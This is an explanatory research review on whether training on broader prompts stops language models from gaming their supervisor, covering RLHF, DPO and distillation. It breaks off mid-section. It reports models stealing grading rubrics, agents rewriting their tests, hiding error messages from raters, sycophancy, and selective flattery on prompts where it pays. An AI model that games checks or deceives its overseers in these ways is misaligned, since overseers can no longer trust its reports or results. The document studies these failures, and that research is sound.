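# Does training on a wider range of prompts stop language models from gaming their supervisor?

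## How models game a supervisor, and which prompts could be broadened

A language model gets much of its final behaviour from a stage of training in which a supervisor scores its answers or supplies answers to copy. The supervisor may be a group of human raters, a model that predicts what raters would prefer, a program that checks whether code runs, or a larger language model. Its scores and examples are a proxy for what people want, and some of them are wrong. A model games its supervisor when it exploits those errors to do better on the proxy without getting better at the task. Much of the literature calls this reward hacking.

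One proposed defence is to train on a wider range of prompts, meaning the questions and instructions that the model answers. A trick that works on one kind of question may not work on another, so training on many kinds should leave fewer tricks that succeed. Developers spend money on prompts and ratings, and they need to know whether more variety improves the model's behaviour. People who rely on a model worry instead about how it will respond to prompts that nobody tried beforehand.

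*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) lists user ratings as a proxy for helpful conversation, benchmark scores as a proxy for competence, and passing tests as a proxy for working code. It also describes a reward model that OpenAI built to give ChatGPT a "nerdy" personality. The reward model happened to score answers higher when they mentioned goblins and similar creatures, so models trained against it mentioned them more. OpenAI then used those outputs to train further models, which also began mentioning the creatures more. In early 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tried to game the grader in about 80% of its attempts at one set of software tasks, using various methods to steal the grading rubric.

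Newer models may cheat less. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) relays a report that the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. The UK government's AI Security Institute found no clear trend between capability and attempted cheating on one of its evaluations, and attributes much of the difference between models to how developers trained them. If so, the choice of training prompts could plausibly be one cause.

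### Two ways to supervise a model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, starts with a pretrained model that developers fine-tune on demonstrations of good answers. They then take a set of prompts, sample two answers to each, and ask people which answer is better. A second model, the reward model, learns from those choices. It gives every prompt x and answer y a number r(x, y), and training adjusts the numbers until this formula fits the raters' choices as well as it can:

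P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)]))

After that the raters can go home. The model under training, called the policy, answers a stream of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm shifts the policy towards whatever scored well. Developers usually charge the policy for straying, so that training maximises

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

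The KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved from the starting model's (zero when the two are the same), and β sets how heavily the policy is penalized for moving. The supervisor in this last stage is the reward model. No person sees the answers that the policy is learning to give unless the developer goes back and collects new ratings. Some developers replace the raters with an AI judge, or the reward model with unit tests and mathematics checkers, but the training loop has the same structure.

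In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model, the student, to imitate a large one, the teacher, using examples instead of scores. For each prompt, the teacher or the student writes a response. At every position in that response, both models assign a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and training shrinks the gap between the two sets of probabilities. A cruder version trains the student only on the tokens that the teacher chose. Here the teacher is the supervisor, and closeness to the teacher is the proxy. In *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation*, Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) point out that a teacher only approximates the right distribution of answers, so a student can move closer to its teacher and further from the truth. They produced this effect experimentally, using a third model as the truth.

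### The gold-measure experiment

Gaming is hard to detect during training because the reward keeps rising even when the model is gaming it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) studied the problem without collecting large numbers of human ratings, by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the human. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of the labels and kept the rest for testing.

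They then optimised against a small reward model, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the one the reward model scores highest is selected. They also scored the results with the gold model at each stage, but did not use those scores in the optimisation.

The proxy score went on rising. The gold score rose, peaked and fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, Gao and colleagues found that the gold score followed

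best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where α reflects the early improvement and β (a different β from the penalty above) the later damage. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β. At twice that distance it is back to zero, so all the optimisation has bought nothing. The researchers chose this curve using values of n up to 1,000, and it still held when they went to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons both gave better gold scores and less gaming.

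The prompts already came from a broad range of natural-language instructions, so ordinary breadth did not prevent the fall. Nobody ran the same experiment on a narrow set, which might have done worse. Showing a reward model the same comparisons four times did not improve the gold score, but four times as many fresh comparisons improved it substantially, because the reward model lacked information that repeating old data could not supply.

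Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design captures the gap between a small model and a large one but leaves out the gap between what raters mark as better and what they actually want.

### What counts as gaming now

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) survey later work in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*. They attribute gaming to a combination of three things: a score that reduces many human concerns to one number, optimisation that exploits the errors in that number, and repeated rounds in which policy and supervisor adapt to each other. Their examples range from padding and flattery to invented reasoning and agents that rewrite the tests meant to check them. They even call the eventual fall in quality a "structural guarantee".

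That last step is too strong, for a reason Wahi (2026) gives in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*. A scorer that adds the same bonus to every answer is wrong everywhere, but a policy can't exploit it because the answers are still ranked correctly. The harm comes from errors that favour some of the answers the policy can reach over others. Gaming also doesn't require quality to fall. Wahi describes a change to a system's instructions that raised an AI judge's pass rate on one criterion from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting vocabulary the judge favoured, while the system's precision at identifying defects did not change.

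Gaming differs from overfitting, though the two can look similar. An overfitted student matches its teacher on the training prompts but not on prompts it hasn't seen. A student that games its teacher, as Tiapkin and colleagues define it, gets closer to the teacher on unseen prompts too, while drifting from the truth. Gao and colleagues treat overfitting as a special case of the same general problem, with the score on a finite sample as the proxy. The two usages are compatible, but the narrower one is more useful here because extra data is the standard remedy for overfitting. If a developer adds prompts and the reward model's score improves on held-out questions, that suggests less overfitting, but it doesn't show whether gaming has decreased, because the same faulty reward model scored those questions.

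### Three sets of prompts under one word

Long answers are the clearest example. Wang and colleagues describe how raters struggle to assess complex answers and often take length as a sign of thoroughness. The reward model then learns to score longer answers higher, which trains the policy to pad.

Suppose raters mostly compared answers to questions like "How does a mortgage work?", where the fuller answer was often better. A user later asks the model what year a treaty took effect and gets four paragraphs. The developer decides to add short factual questions to the training data, but must choose which part to add them to.

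People use "broadening the prompts" to mean either giving short questions to the raters or giving them only to the policy. If the raters get the questions, they will prefer the brief answers, and the reward model gets evidence that longer answers are not always better. If only the policy gets them, the reward model doesn't change. It still rewards long answers, even to short questions, so the policy is trained to pad the answers that the developer hoped to shorten.

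| Set of prompts | In RLHF | In distillation | What widening it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those the supervisor learned from | Prompts on which raters compared answers | Prompts in the teacher's own training | Correct some of the proxy's errors |
| Those the policy trains on | Prompts the policy answers for a score | Prompts on which the student imitates the teacher | Change where, and how consistently, the policy follows the proxy |
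| Those met in use | Whatever users send | Whatever users send | Users decide this; a developer can only sample it for testing |

Prompt coverage is how well the training prompts in the table represent those in the last row, where damage can also go unnoticed. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes models that learned from answers graded against rubrics, which are written lists of criteria. In the medical experiment, the gold score on a separate set of health questions peaked at 31.2% around training step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. The damage was largest on prompts unlike the training ones.

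### Number, variety and the answers themselves

The number of prompts and their variety can change separately. If a developer with ten thousand news articles to summarise collects ninety thousand more, the number of prompts grows tenfold but their variety hardly changes. Replacing half of the original articles with coding problems and legal questions increases the variety while keeping the number the same. Experiments often change one and describe the result in terms of the other. Tiapkin and colleagues, for instance, call a dataset more diverse when it has more distinct prompts and fewer responses to each, though all the prompts in a given run come from the same source dataset.

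Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-measure design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model. They grew the reward model's data by adding prompts, from 2 up to 1,000, with 300 comparisons for each. The best gold score they could reach rose slowly, roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by about 40%. The training prompts and the 128 unseen test prompts all came from one mixture of user questions, about a third of them on coding, so the result applies to adding more prompts of a familiar kind. The effect of new prompts also can't be separated from the effect of new comparisons, because each new prompt came with 300 of them.

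A reward model learns from particular answers, and optimisation may lead the policy to write kinds of answers that the reward model never saw, even to familiar prompts. Counting prompts also doesn't measure response coverage, which is how well the answers in the reward model's training data match those the policy writes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) similarly defines a "reward-model generalization gap" as the difference between how well a reward model predicts preferences on its training data and how well it predicts them on what the optimised policy writes.

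Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) illustrate this in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, though it was not their main purpose. They trained AI judges on about 21,800 pairs of human-written stories, trained policies on up to 90,000 other story prompts, and tested on 1,000 more. All three sets came from the same broad creative-writing source, so prompt coverage was about as good as one could ask. Even so, in one run the policy's gold rating climbed to 803 and then fell to 501 by step 460. In another, 94% of the policy's stories began with the same line at the point where the gold model rated the policy highest. The gold model, which had also learned from human stories, still rated that policy highly, so a gold measure can have its own gaps in response coverage.

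The long-answer example shows why gaps in the two kinds of coverage need different fixes. Gao and colleagues distinguish two cases. In one, length correlates with quality on the training data but not elsewhere, which new prompts could expose. In the other, longer answers tend to contain something useful, such as information, but the length itself never helped. The reward model then needs pairs in which the longer answer contains no more information than the shorter one, and these pairs could use the old prompts. Wahi adds that an error can occur close to the policy's starting behaviour, on familiar prompts and answers. Wider coverage does not remove such an error if the raters share it.

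### Three possible outcomes

An experiment that broadens the prompts can end in one of three ways.

A model may game the supervisor on all prompts. In that case, it gives a short answer to the question about the treaty and also to brief questions on subjects absent from training. Showing this requires a gold measure and test prompts from well outside the training range, because a better score from the supervisor is not enough.

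Gaming will likely stay the same when the developer broadens only the policy's prompts and the reward model makes the same mistake on all of them.

Gaming may instead disappear on some prompts and persist on others. This is easy to miss, because average behaviour improves while the remaining failures are on prompts nobody tested. Rogero cites an Anthropic finding that a model which learned to game its training tasks also became more prone to deception and to sabotaging safety research. RLHF then removed that behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks, so a developer who tested only the chats would have thought the problem was solved.

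## What broader prompts can and cannot correct in theory

A reward model's scores are slightly wrong even on the prompts and answers it learned from. In use, the prompts come from users, and the answers come from a policy trained to score highly. A short calculation gives an upper limit on the average error in use and separates the part due to the prompts from the part due to the answers.

### An upper limit on the error in use

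Let e(x, y) be the size of the supervisor's error on answer y to prompt x, measured against true quality. To get the average error in use, multiply e(x, y) by the probability that a user sends x and the probability that the policy answers y, then add up over all prompts and answers. Each of those probabilities equals the matching probability in the training data times a ratio, which is how much more common that prompt or answer is in use than in training. Replacing every ratio with the largest one can only raise the total, so

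average error in use ≤ largest prompt ratio × largest response ratio × average training error

Suppose medical questions make up 1% of the training prompts and 10% of what users send, so their prompt ratio is 10. Suppose also that the policy gives some answers 1,000 times as often as they appear in the training data. This is plausible because best-of-n selection can make an answer up to n times as likely, and Gao and colleagues took n as high as 60,000. If the average training error is 0.001, the limit is 10 × 1,000 × 0.001 = 10, which rules nothing out because no error on this scale can exceed 1.

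The developer now collects medical questions until they make up 10% of the training prompts too. The prompt ratio falls to 1, and the limit falls from 10 to 1. That still rules nothing out, because no error can exceed 1. Lowering the limit to 0.1 would take a response ratio of 100 instead of 1,000, or a training error ten times smaller.

The real error sometimes equals this upper limit. Suppose a reward model is right about everything except medical answers that are confidently made up, where its error is 1. Medical questions are 1% of the training prompts and 10% of the prompts in use, and a thousandth of the medical answers in the training data are made up. The average training error is then 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001. If the policy makes up an answer to every medical question, the average error in use is 0.1, which is exactly 10 × 1,000 × 0.00001. If medical questions are raised to 10% of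 the training prompts but the reward model's scores stay the same, the prompt ratio drops to 1 and the average training error rises tenfold, because the faulty cases are now more common in the data. The error in use stays at 0.1. The new prompts help only if raters mark down the made-up answers and the reward model learns from those ratings.

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove a less pessimistic version. It limits the gap between the average score a policy receives and the average it deserves:

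gap ≤ C(prompt) × C(policy) × √(mean squared training error)

C(prompt) is the root-mean-square of the prompt ratios over the training prompts, and C(policy) is the same quantity for the answers, taken at the worst prompt. In the medical example, C(prompt) is about 1.35 instead of 10, because a mismatch that affects a tenth of users' prompts has a limited effect on an average. C(policy) is about 32, and the mean squared error is at most 0.001. The limit therefore starts at 1.35 and matching the prompts lowers it to 1, so the broader prompts achieve even less by this measure. Tang and colleagues note that the two factors have different causes and need different remedies.

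Broader training helps most when it adds kinds of prompt that were missing. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) analyses a method that guards against overrated answers by choosing a pessimistic reward model. The paper bounds the method's loss on a new set of prompts by an amount proportional to the largest prompt ratio divided by √N, where N is the number of comparisons and a prompt ratio is a prompt's share of the new set divided by its share of training. A ratio of 10 therefore requires a hundred times as many comparisons as a ratio of 1 for the same guarantee. If medical questions make up 10% of the new set but never appear in training, their ratio is infinite and there is no guarantee. Making them even 0.1% of the training prompts would bring the ratio down to 100. These ratios are hard to estimate from real text.

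### Which answers the data must cover

The response ratio depends partly on the training method. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, is a popular method that skips the reward model. It starts from a known formula for the policy that best trades reward against the KL penalty:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here π₀ is the starting model, β is the weight of the penalty, and Z(x) makes the probabilities for each prompt add up to one. Solving the formula for the reward shows that any policy π implies a reward r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)), plus a term that depends only on the prompt. DPO puts this implied reward into the formula for raters' choices and fits the policy directly to a fixed set of comparisons. The policy generates no answers during this training, unlike in online RLHF, where the KL penalty applies to the answers it generates.

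Because both methods derive from one formula, researchers often treated them as equivalent. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, proved that they need different things from the data. They assume that the starting model wrote the answers that raters compared, and they define two conditions:

- Global coverage holds if there is a number C such that no policy at all makes any answer more than C times as likely as the starting model does.
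- Local coverage requires this only of policies within a given KL divergence of the starting model, and C may depend on that distance.

DPO can fail without global coverage. The proof uses a single prompt with three possible answers, of which the starting model writes only the first two, so the comparisons contain no information about the third. Take β = 0.1, and suppose DPO arrives at a policy whose implied reward is 0.01 too low on both familiar answers. That is a very good fit. But it makes each of them about 9.5% less likely than it should be, since exp(−0.01/0.1) is about 0.905, and the missing probability can only go to the third answer, which may be terrible. The KL divergence from the starting model is now infinite, and so is the loss on the objective that DPO was supposed to optimise. (A real language model gives every string some probability, so its ratios are finite, though they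 can be enormous.)

Online RLHF avoids this failure because its reward model's scores are bounded. Suppose they always lie between −R and R. The starting model has no KL penalty, so its score minus penalty is at least −R. The trained policy must do at least as well, and its score is at most R, so its penalty, β × KL, is at most 2R. Its KL divergence from the starting model is therefore at most 2R/β, and local coverage gives the largest response ratio within that distance. The same step as in the calculation above then shows that the policy's shortfall from the best one is at most a constant times C times the square root of the reward model's mean squared error. DPO has a guarantee of the same form, but with the global C, which is never smaller than the local one and can be far larger. DPO needs the global C because its implied reward has no built-in bound, so its policy can fall outside that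 distance.

Song and colleagues offer this as an explanation of why online methods are less prone to gaming. Its strength depends on the size of the local C, which they concede can grow exponentially. For example, a policy with a KL divergence of only 1 that gives one answer a tenth of the time may have made that answer about 22,000 times more likely. They assume that the local C is reasonable but do not show it.

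In their experiments, they added to DPO a KL penalty measured on text that the policy writes during training, which needs no new labels. On a summarisation task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the penalty raised the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from 44.4% to 50.5% and lowered the KL divergence from 69 to 49. Both versions trained on the same prompts, so the gain came entirely from how training treated the answers. The new method still did worse than full online RLHF, which suggests that coverage doesn't fully explain the gap between DPO and online RLHF.

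Both conditions concern answers to prompts that have some probability in the training distribution, and the theorems are about the policy's performance on that same distribution. The theorems don't apply to kinds of user questions that training left out. Adding such questions to training brings them within scope, but it also gives the starting model more answers to cover. For a given starting model, adding prompts can only raise the largest response ratio or leave it unchanged.

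### Later results on coverage

Global coverage isn't always enough for DPO either. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives an example with three answers whose true rewards are 2, 3 and 1. The starting model writes each a third of the time, so global coverage holds, because no policy can make any answer more than three times as likely. But the model has only one adjustable number, and raising it makes the first answer more likely and the second less likely. If nearly all the comparisons are between the first answer and the third, the first usually wins, so DPO raises the number. This makes the second answer, which is the best, less likely and lowers the average reward. It happens even with unlimited comparisons that perfectly reflect the true rewards.

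Song and colleagues rule out this failure by assuming that DPO fits the rewards closely, which a policy with one adjustable number cannot do. Real language models have many more parameters, but still far fewer than there are pairs of prompts and answers. Gopalan and colleagues show that DPO would have moved the policy in the right direction if most comparisons had been between the first answer and the second. So how often each kind of comparison appears can matter as much as whether it appears at all, and broadening the prompts changes those frequencies in ways that can help or hurt.

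Other work has relaxed the requirement on the data. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (2025) proves that a suitable algorithm can get close to the best KL-penalised policy when the data cover that one policy, and that no algorithm using fixed data can do without such coverage. Song and colleagues suspect that ordinary RLHF needs more, because a KL penalty does too little to discourage poorly covered answers. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that limiting the KL divergence does not necessarily limit the response ratio.

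Coverage can also improve during training. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) studies DPO in rounds, with the latest policy writing the answers for each new batch of comparisons. With large enough batches, every round brings the policy nearer to the best one, which makes the next batch more informative. The number of comparisons needed to reach an error of ε grows with log(1/ε), compared with 1/ε² for a learner restricted to the starting model's answers. At ε = 0.01, those factors are about 5 and 10,000, ignoring constants. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) gives conditions under which a simplified version of PPO, the standard online algorithm, preserves coverage from one step to the next. One condition is that every policy gives every answer a nonzero probability.

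These gains all come from the answers, since Kim and colleagues keep the prompt distribution fixed. They also assume that every label follows the true rewards. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) does address unfamiliar tasks, by training for the worst case over a range of possible shifts instead of collecting prompts from each.

### Random errors and faulty labels

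More prompts are very good at reducing random error. When a developer estimates a policy's average score from n prompts with K answers to each, Tang and colleagues show that the uncertainty has a limit proportional to

1/√n + 1/√(nK)

With 10,000 answers in total, 100 prompts with 100 answers each give 0.11, while 10,000 prompts with one answer each give 0.02. Extra answers to the same prompts can't make up for having too few prompts. If processing a new prompt takes eight times as much compute as generating another answer, the best allocation is four answers per prompt. But the prompts have to come from the same distribution as the prompts in use, and the part of the limit that reflects the reward model's own errors doesn't depend on the number of prompts, so even with a million prompts a developer would have a very precise estimate of a score that may still be wrong.

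Labels are a separate expense from prompts, and a fixed labelling budget buys fewer labels per type of prompt as the range grows. If 10,000 comparisons are spread evenly over 10 types, each type gets 1,000, enough to estimate how often raters prefer the shorter answer to within about 1.6 percentage points (one standard error). Over 1,000 types, each gets 10 comparisons and the standard error is about 16 points. A reward model can apply some of what it learns about one type to another, which reduces the loss of accuracy, but this works best when the types are alike, and similar types add less variety. So a developer who broadens the labelled prompts on a fixed budget lowers the prompt ratio but may raise the training error by more.

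Spending the budget on more prompts is not always best. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) simulated the choice between more prompts and more answers per prompt for the test sets that developers use to predict how a reward model will perform in training. For the same number of comparisons, more answers per prompt improved predictions for best-of-n selection, though the benefit faded quickly with a small budget. It made no significant difference for PPO.

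All of this concerns labels that are right on average. The limits above measure error against true quality, which nobody observes, and Tang and colleagues acknowledge that preference labels typically don't reveal it. Think of a label as true quality plus the rater's bias. Then

score − true quality = (score − label) + bias

Training shrinks the first term on the right, and a test on held-out labels measures only that term. Suppose raters score every padded answer 0.3 above its true value. A reward model that copied them perfectly would have zero error on fresh labels from the same raters, however wide the range of prompts, and would still overrate every padded answer by 0.3.

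*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows how this can happen with sensible raters. In one example, an assistant installs software and can redirect error messages so that the user never sees them. A rater who sees a clean log may reasonably believe that the installation worked, and so prefers it to a log that shows an error. The paper proves that RLHF then favours whichever policy looks best to the rater, even with infinitely many comparisons. People also miss visible faults. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites a 2022 finding that people checking a model's summaries missed more than half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time.

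New prompts can still expose a bias that raters have only on some questions. For example, raters who reward padding elsewhere may not reward it in answers to short factual questions. If raters have the same bias on every question, the labels for the new prompts will contain it too.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses how optimisation affects a bias of this sort, in this case sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's false belief. Suppose half of the starting model's answers to a prompt endorse the belief, and the reward model scores all of those one point higher than the rest. With a KL penalty of weight 1, the best policy endorses the belief 73% of the time, and with a weight of 0.5 it does so 88% of the time. The calculation uses only the scores for that prompt, so accurate scores on any number of other prompts would not change the result,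 provided the policy can adjust its answers to each prompt separately.

### Why a rare trick can survive

That last condition suggests a way for gaming to persist when the training prompts are broad. The following arithmetic is an illustration and does not come from an experiment. Suppose a tactic such as flattery raises the supervisor's score by g on a share p of the prompts and lowers it by c on all the others. A policy that uses the tactic everywhere changes its average score by

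pg − (1 − p)c

which is positive only if pg is greater than (1 − p)c. A policy that uses the tactic only where it works gains pg, which is positive whenever g is. This assumes that the policy can tell from the prompt which case it is in.

Take g = 1 and c = 0.2, and let the developer broaden a narrow set of prompts, half of them vulnerable to the tactic, until the vulnerable share is 2%:

| Use of the tactic | Narrow prompts (p = 0.5) | Broad prompts (p = 0.02) |
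|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0 |
| On every prompt | +0.40 | −0.176 |
| Only on cue | +0.50 | +0.02 |

On the narrow set of prompts, a policy that flatters everyone scores nearly as well as one that flatters only the people on whom flattery works. Broadening the set removes the reward for flattering everyone, and a developer would see flattery disappear from 98% of the prompts. But the selective policy still scores slightly higher than an honest one.

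The tactic can work even if the cue is imperfect. If the policy recognises 90% of the vulnerable prompts and mistakes 5% of the others for vulnerable ones, its average gain is 0.018 − 0.0098, or about +0.008. If it mistakes 10%, it makes a slight loss. At these values, the tactic produces a net gain as long as the false alarm rate is less than about a tenth of the correct detection rate. Broader prompts could therefore also help by including harmless prompts that closely resemble the vulnerable ones, which would make the cue less reliable. Adding variety alone, such as more coding problems, wouldn't do this.

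In the ideal case, it does not matter that the average gain is only 0.02. In the formula for the best policy, the answer to each prompt depends only on the rewards for that prompt, so p has no effect. The KL penalty does not change this, because a policy that changes its behaviour on 2% of prompts is penalised only on those. Actual training may not reach the best policy, because one set of parameters serves every prompt, a rare reward gives a weak signal, and training may stop before the policy has learned to tell the vulnerable prompts from the rest. Researchers have tested whether policies learn this distinction, using user ratings when only a few of the users could be manipulated. Making the vulnerable prompts rarer may slow that learning, but it does not change g. To remove the incentive, the developer has to get the supervisor to stop rewarding the tactic on the prompts where it works.

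## Distilling an imperfect teacher with more or fewer prompts

The best experimental case for training on more prompts comes from distillation. Tiapkin and colleagues trained students on the same number of teacher responses, spread over more or fewer prompts, and found that students with fewer prompts ended up further from the truth. Later experiments in which students write their own training text complicate this result, because one of those students went wrong despite training on about 17,000 prompts.

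### An oracle to check the teacher against

In ordinary distillation, nobody can check whether a student that moves closer to its teacher also moves closer to the truth. The truth is what a good human expert would write, and there is no way to compute the probability that an expert would write a particular sentence. Tiapkin and colleagues replaced the expert with a third language model, which they call the oracle, and treated its distribution of answers as correct.

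The oracle was Flan-T5-XL, which has 3 billion parameters. The teachers and students came from the T5 family and had 77 million, 250 million or 800 million parameters. The prompts came from three public datasets: news articles to summarise (XSum), English sentences to translate into German (WMT-14), and a mixed collection of instructions (Natural Instructions).

Training had two stages. In the first, the oracle answered between 25,000 and 100,000 prompts, depending on the task, and both the teacher and the student learned from those answers. In the second, neither learned from the oracle, and the student imitated the teacher on a larger set of prompts: 200,000 for summarisation, 450,000 for translation and 500,000 for instructions. The teacher was smaller than the oracle and was trained on only a limited sample of its answers, so it made errors that the student could learn.

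The researchers then measured two distances on prompts not used in training. The proxy was the KL divergence between teacher and student, and the gold measure was the KL divergence between oracle and student. They define teacher hacking as the student getting closer to the teacher but farther from the oracle as training continues.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a prompt has two possible summaries, A and B. The oracle writes A 70% of the time, the teacher writes it 50% of the time, and the student starts at 90%. As the student learns from the teacher, its share of A falls steadily towards 50%. Its KL divergence from the oracle starts at 0.15, reaches zero when the student passes 70%, and rises to 0.08 by the time the student matches the teacher. Stopping at 70% would give the most accurate student, but finding that point requires access to the oracle.

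### Fifty passes over the same responses

In the main experiment, an 800-million-parameter teacher wrote one response to each of the 200,000 summarisation prompts. A 250-million-parameter student then made 50 complete training passes through that fixed set. The student's distance from the teacher kept falling. Its distance from the oracle fell from roughly 21 to a little under 19, then rose by about one unit at most. Plotting one distance against the other gives a U-shaped curve. It resembles the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues found with reward models, but is upside down because a smaller distance is better.

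So the damage was modest, and after 50 epochs the student was still closer to the oracle than at the start. The gold measure also worsened on translation and instruction following, and with two other measures of the gap between the student's and the teacher's probabilities.

Teacher hacking was harder to distinguish from overfitting with the smallest student, which had 77 million parameters. When its teacher had 800 million parameters, the student moved away from the oracle but also moved slightly away from the teacher on unseen prompts, which is ordinary overfitting. When its teacher had 250 million parameters, the student's distance from the teacher levelled off while its distance from the oracle grew. Tiapkin and colleagues count this as teacher hacking, although their definition requires the distance from the teacher to fall.

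### The same budget spread over fewer prompts

A developer who pays for teacher responses can spend the money on many prompts or on several responses to each of a few. Tiapkin and colleagues compared three ways of spending the same budget. For summarisation, the numbers were:

| Prompts | Responses to each | Total responses | Distance from teacher | Distance from oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 1 | 200,000 | Almost the same in all three | Smallest |
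| 100,000 | 2 | 200,000 | Almost the same in all three | Larger |
| 40,000 | 5 | 200,000 | Almost the same in all three | Largest |

The training loss was also nearly the same in all three runs. Without an oracle, a developer would have seen no reason to prefer 200,000 prompts to 40,000, even when testing on held-out prompts, but the students trained on fewer prompts had drifted further from the oracle. Instruction following showed the same pattern. In translation, cutting the number of prompts had almost no effect, which the researchers attributed to the dataset's short and fairly uniform sentences.

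Sampling error alone does not seem to explain the difference. The teacher's systematic errors were the same in every run, and five summaries of one article overlap a good deal, so the extra prompts may have given the student a more accurate picture of the teacher. But if that were the whole explanation, the student should also have ended up closer to the teacher on unseen prompts, and it hardly did. Two students can be equally far from the teacher while one is nearer the oracle, and the experiment does not identify which errors put the other one further away.

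The summarisation student also got closer to both the teacher and the oracle when the researchers kept every prompt and had the teacher write two or three responses to each. On translation, the extra responses clearly improved the gold measure, even though the number of prompts had made no difference there.

### Fresh responses and a warning sign

The best results came from runs that added no new prompts. In these runs, the teacher or the student wrote a new response to every prompt in each epoch, so the student never trained on the same response twice. Teacher hacking did not appear over 50 epochs. The student's distance from the oracle kept falling and reached about 17 on the summarisation task, while the lowest distance with fixed responses was a little under 19.

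Mixing text that the student had just written with the fixed set was often enough. When 10% of the training batches contained such new text, the gold measure levelled off instead of getting worse, and at 50% the problem disappeared. Stopping early also worked, as the gold measure stayed stable in runs of one to three epochs on fixed responses. A developer who passes through the data only once or twice would face little risk from this effect, at least with models like these.

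Tiapkin and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't require an oracle. With fresh responses, the student's distance from the teacher followed a power law,

distance = a × t^(−b)

where t is the amount of training and a and b are constants. This means that each doubling of t reduces the distance by the same percentage. If the distance is 16 after one epoch and 14 after two, it should be about 12.3 after four and 10.7 after eight. On a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, the points form a straight line. With fixed responses, the curve bent away from that line, and the bend coincided with teacher hacking.

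A developer could watch for such a bend in a real training run, since they can always measure the distance from the teacher. A bend would be a reason to stop or to generate new responses, but it wouldn't show much about how bad the problem was. The three runs in the fixed-budget comparison had nearly identical proxy curves, even though they differed on the gold measure. Ordinary overfitting also bends the curve.

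### More prompts of the same kind

All of these models were small by current standards, and their outputs were short, at most 80 tokens for a translation, 128 for a summary and 256 for an answer to an instruction. The harm appeared only after many more passes through the data than the one to three that were safe. The language model that stood in for the truth came from the same family as the teacher and student, so the experiment does not measure any error that all three share.

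The more important limit for the question of breadth is that the training and test prompts for each task came from the same collection. Even in the varied instruction dataset, a random fifth of the half a million prompts contains nearly every type of task. The comparison therefore shows that more prompts of the same kind can help. To test breadth, the researchers would have needed to compare training on the same number of prompts from one type of task and from many, measuring the student's distance from the oracle on types in neither set.

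### One prompt can be enough

On-policy distillation, in which the student writes the training text, has since become common. Developers have used it for large models such as Qwen3, DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3. It resembles the fresh-response condition in which teacher hacking did not appear, because the student writes new answers at every step.

The number of prompts seems to matter much less here. Fu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models II*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter student on a single mathematics problem, generating 64 answers to it for each update. After 300 steps, the student averaged 68.5% on three mathematics tests, compared with 69.8% for a student trained on about 17,000 problems. It had improved 87% as much as the other student. By step 1,000 the gap had grown, with scores of 68.4% and 72.1%. Training on a problem that the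 student never solved worked about as well as training on an easy one.

A single problem works because the student's answers to it vary and change during training. Fu and colleagues sorted the positions the student reached when training on the full set into 200 groups, based on the teacher's internal representation of the text up to each position. Answers to one problem reached 71.5% of the groups, and answers to 16 problems with different content reached 98.9%. Training on those 16 matched training on the full set. Even everyday chat messages that posed no mathematics problem came close.

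The test scores come from answer keys, not from the teacher, so they can serve as a gold measure of mathematical ability. By that measure, the student did not collapse after a thousand training steps on one prompt. The experiment did not test whether the student picked up other errors from its teacher.

*A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) describes a study in which a larger set of prompts made results worse when the responses came from the student before training, but better when the student kept writing new ones during training. The evidence is thin because the study ran some configurations only once and the runs used unequal amounts of text.

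### When the student's own text misleads the teacher

On-policy distillation has a weakness that fixed data does not. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mismatch Matters*, studied the common version in which each token that the student writes gets a score:

a = log(teacher's probability of the token) − log(student's probability of the token)

A positive score makes the token more likely in future, a negative score makes it less likely, and a score of zero has no effect. Both probabilities depend on the text so far, which the student wrote.

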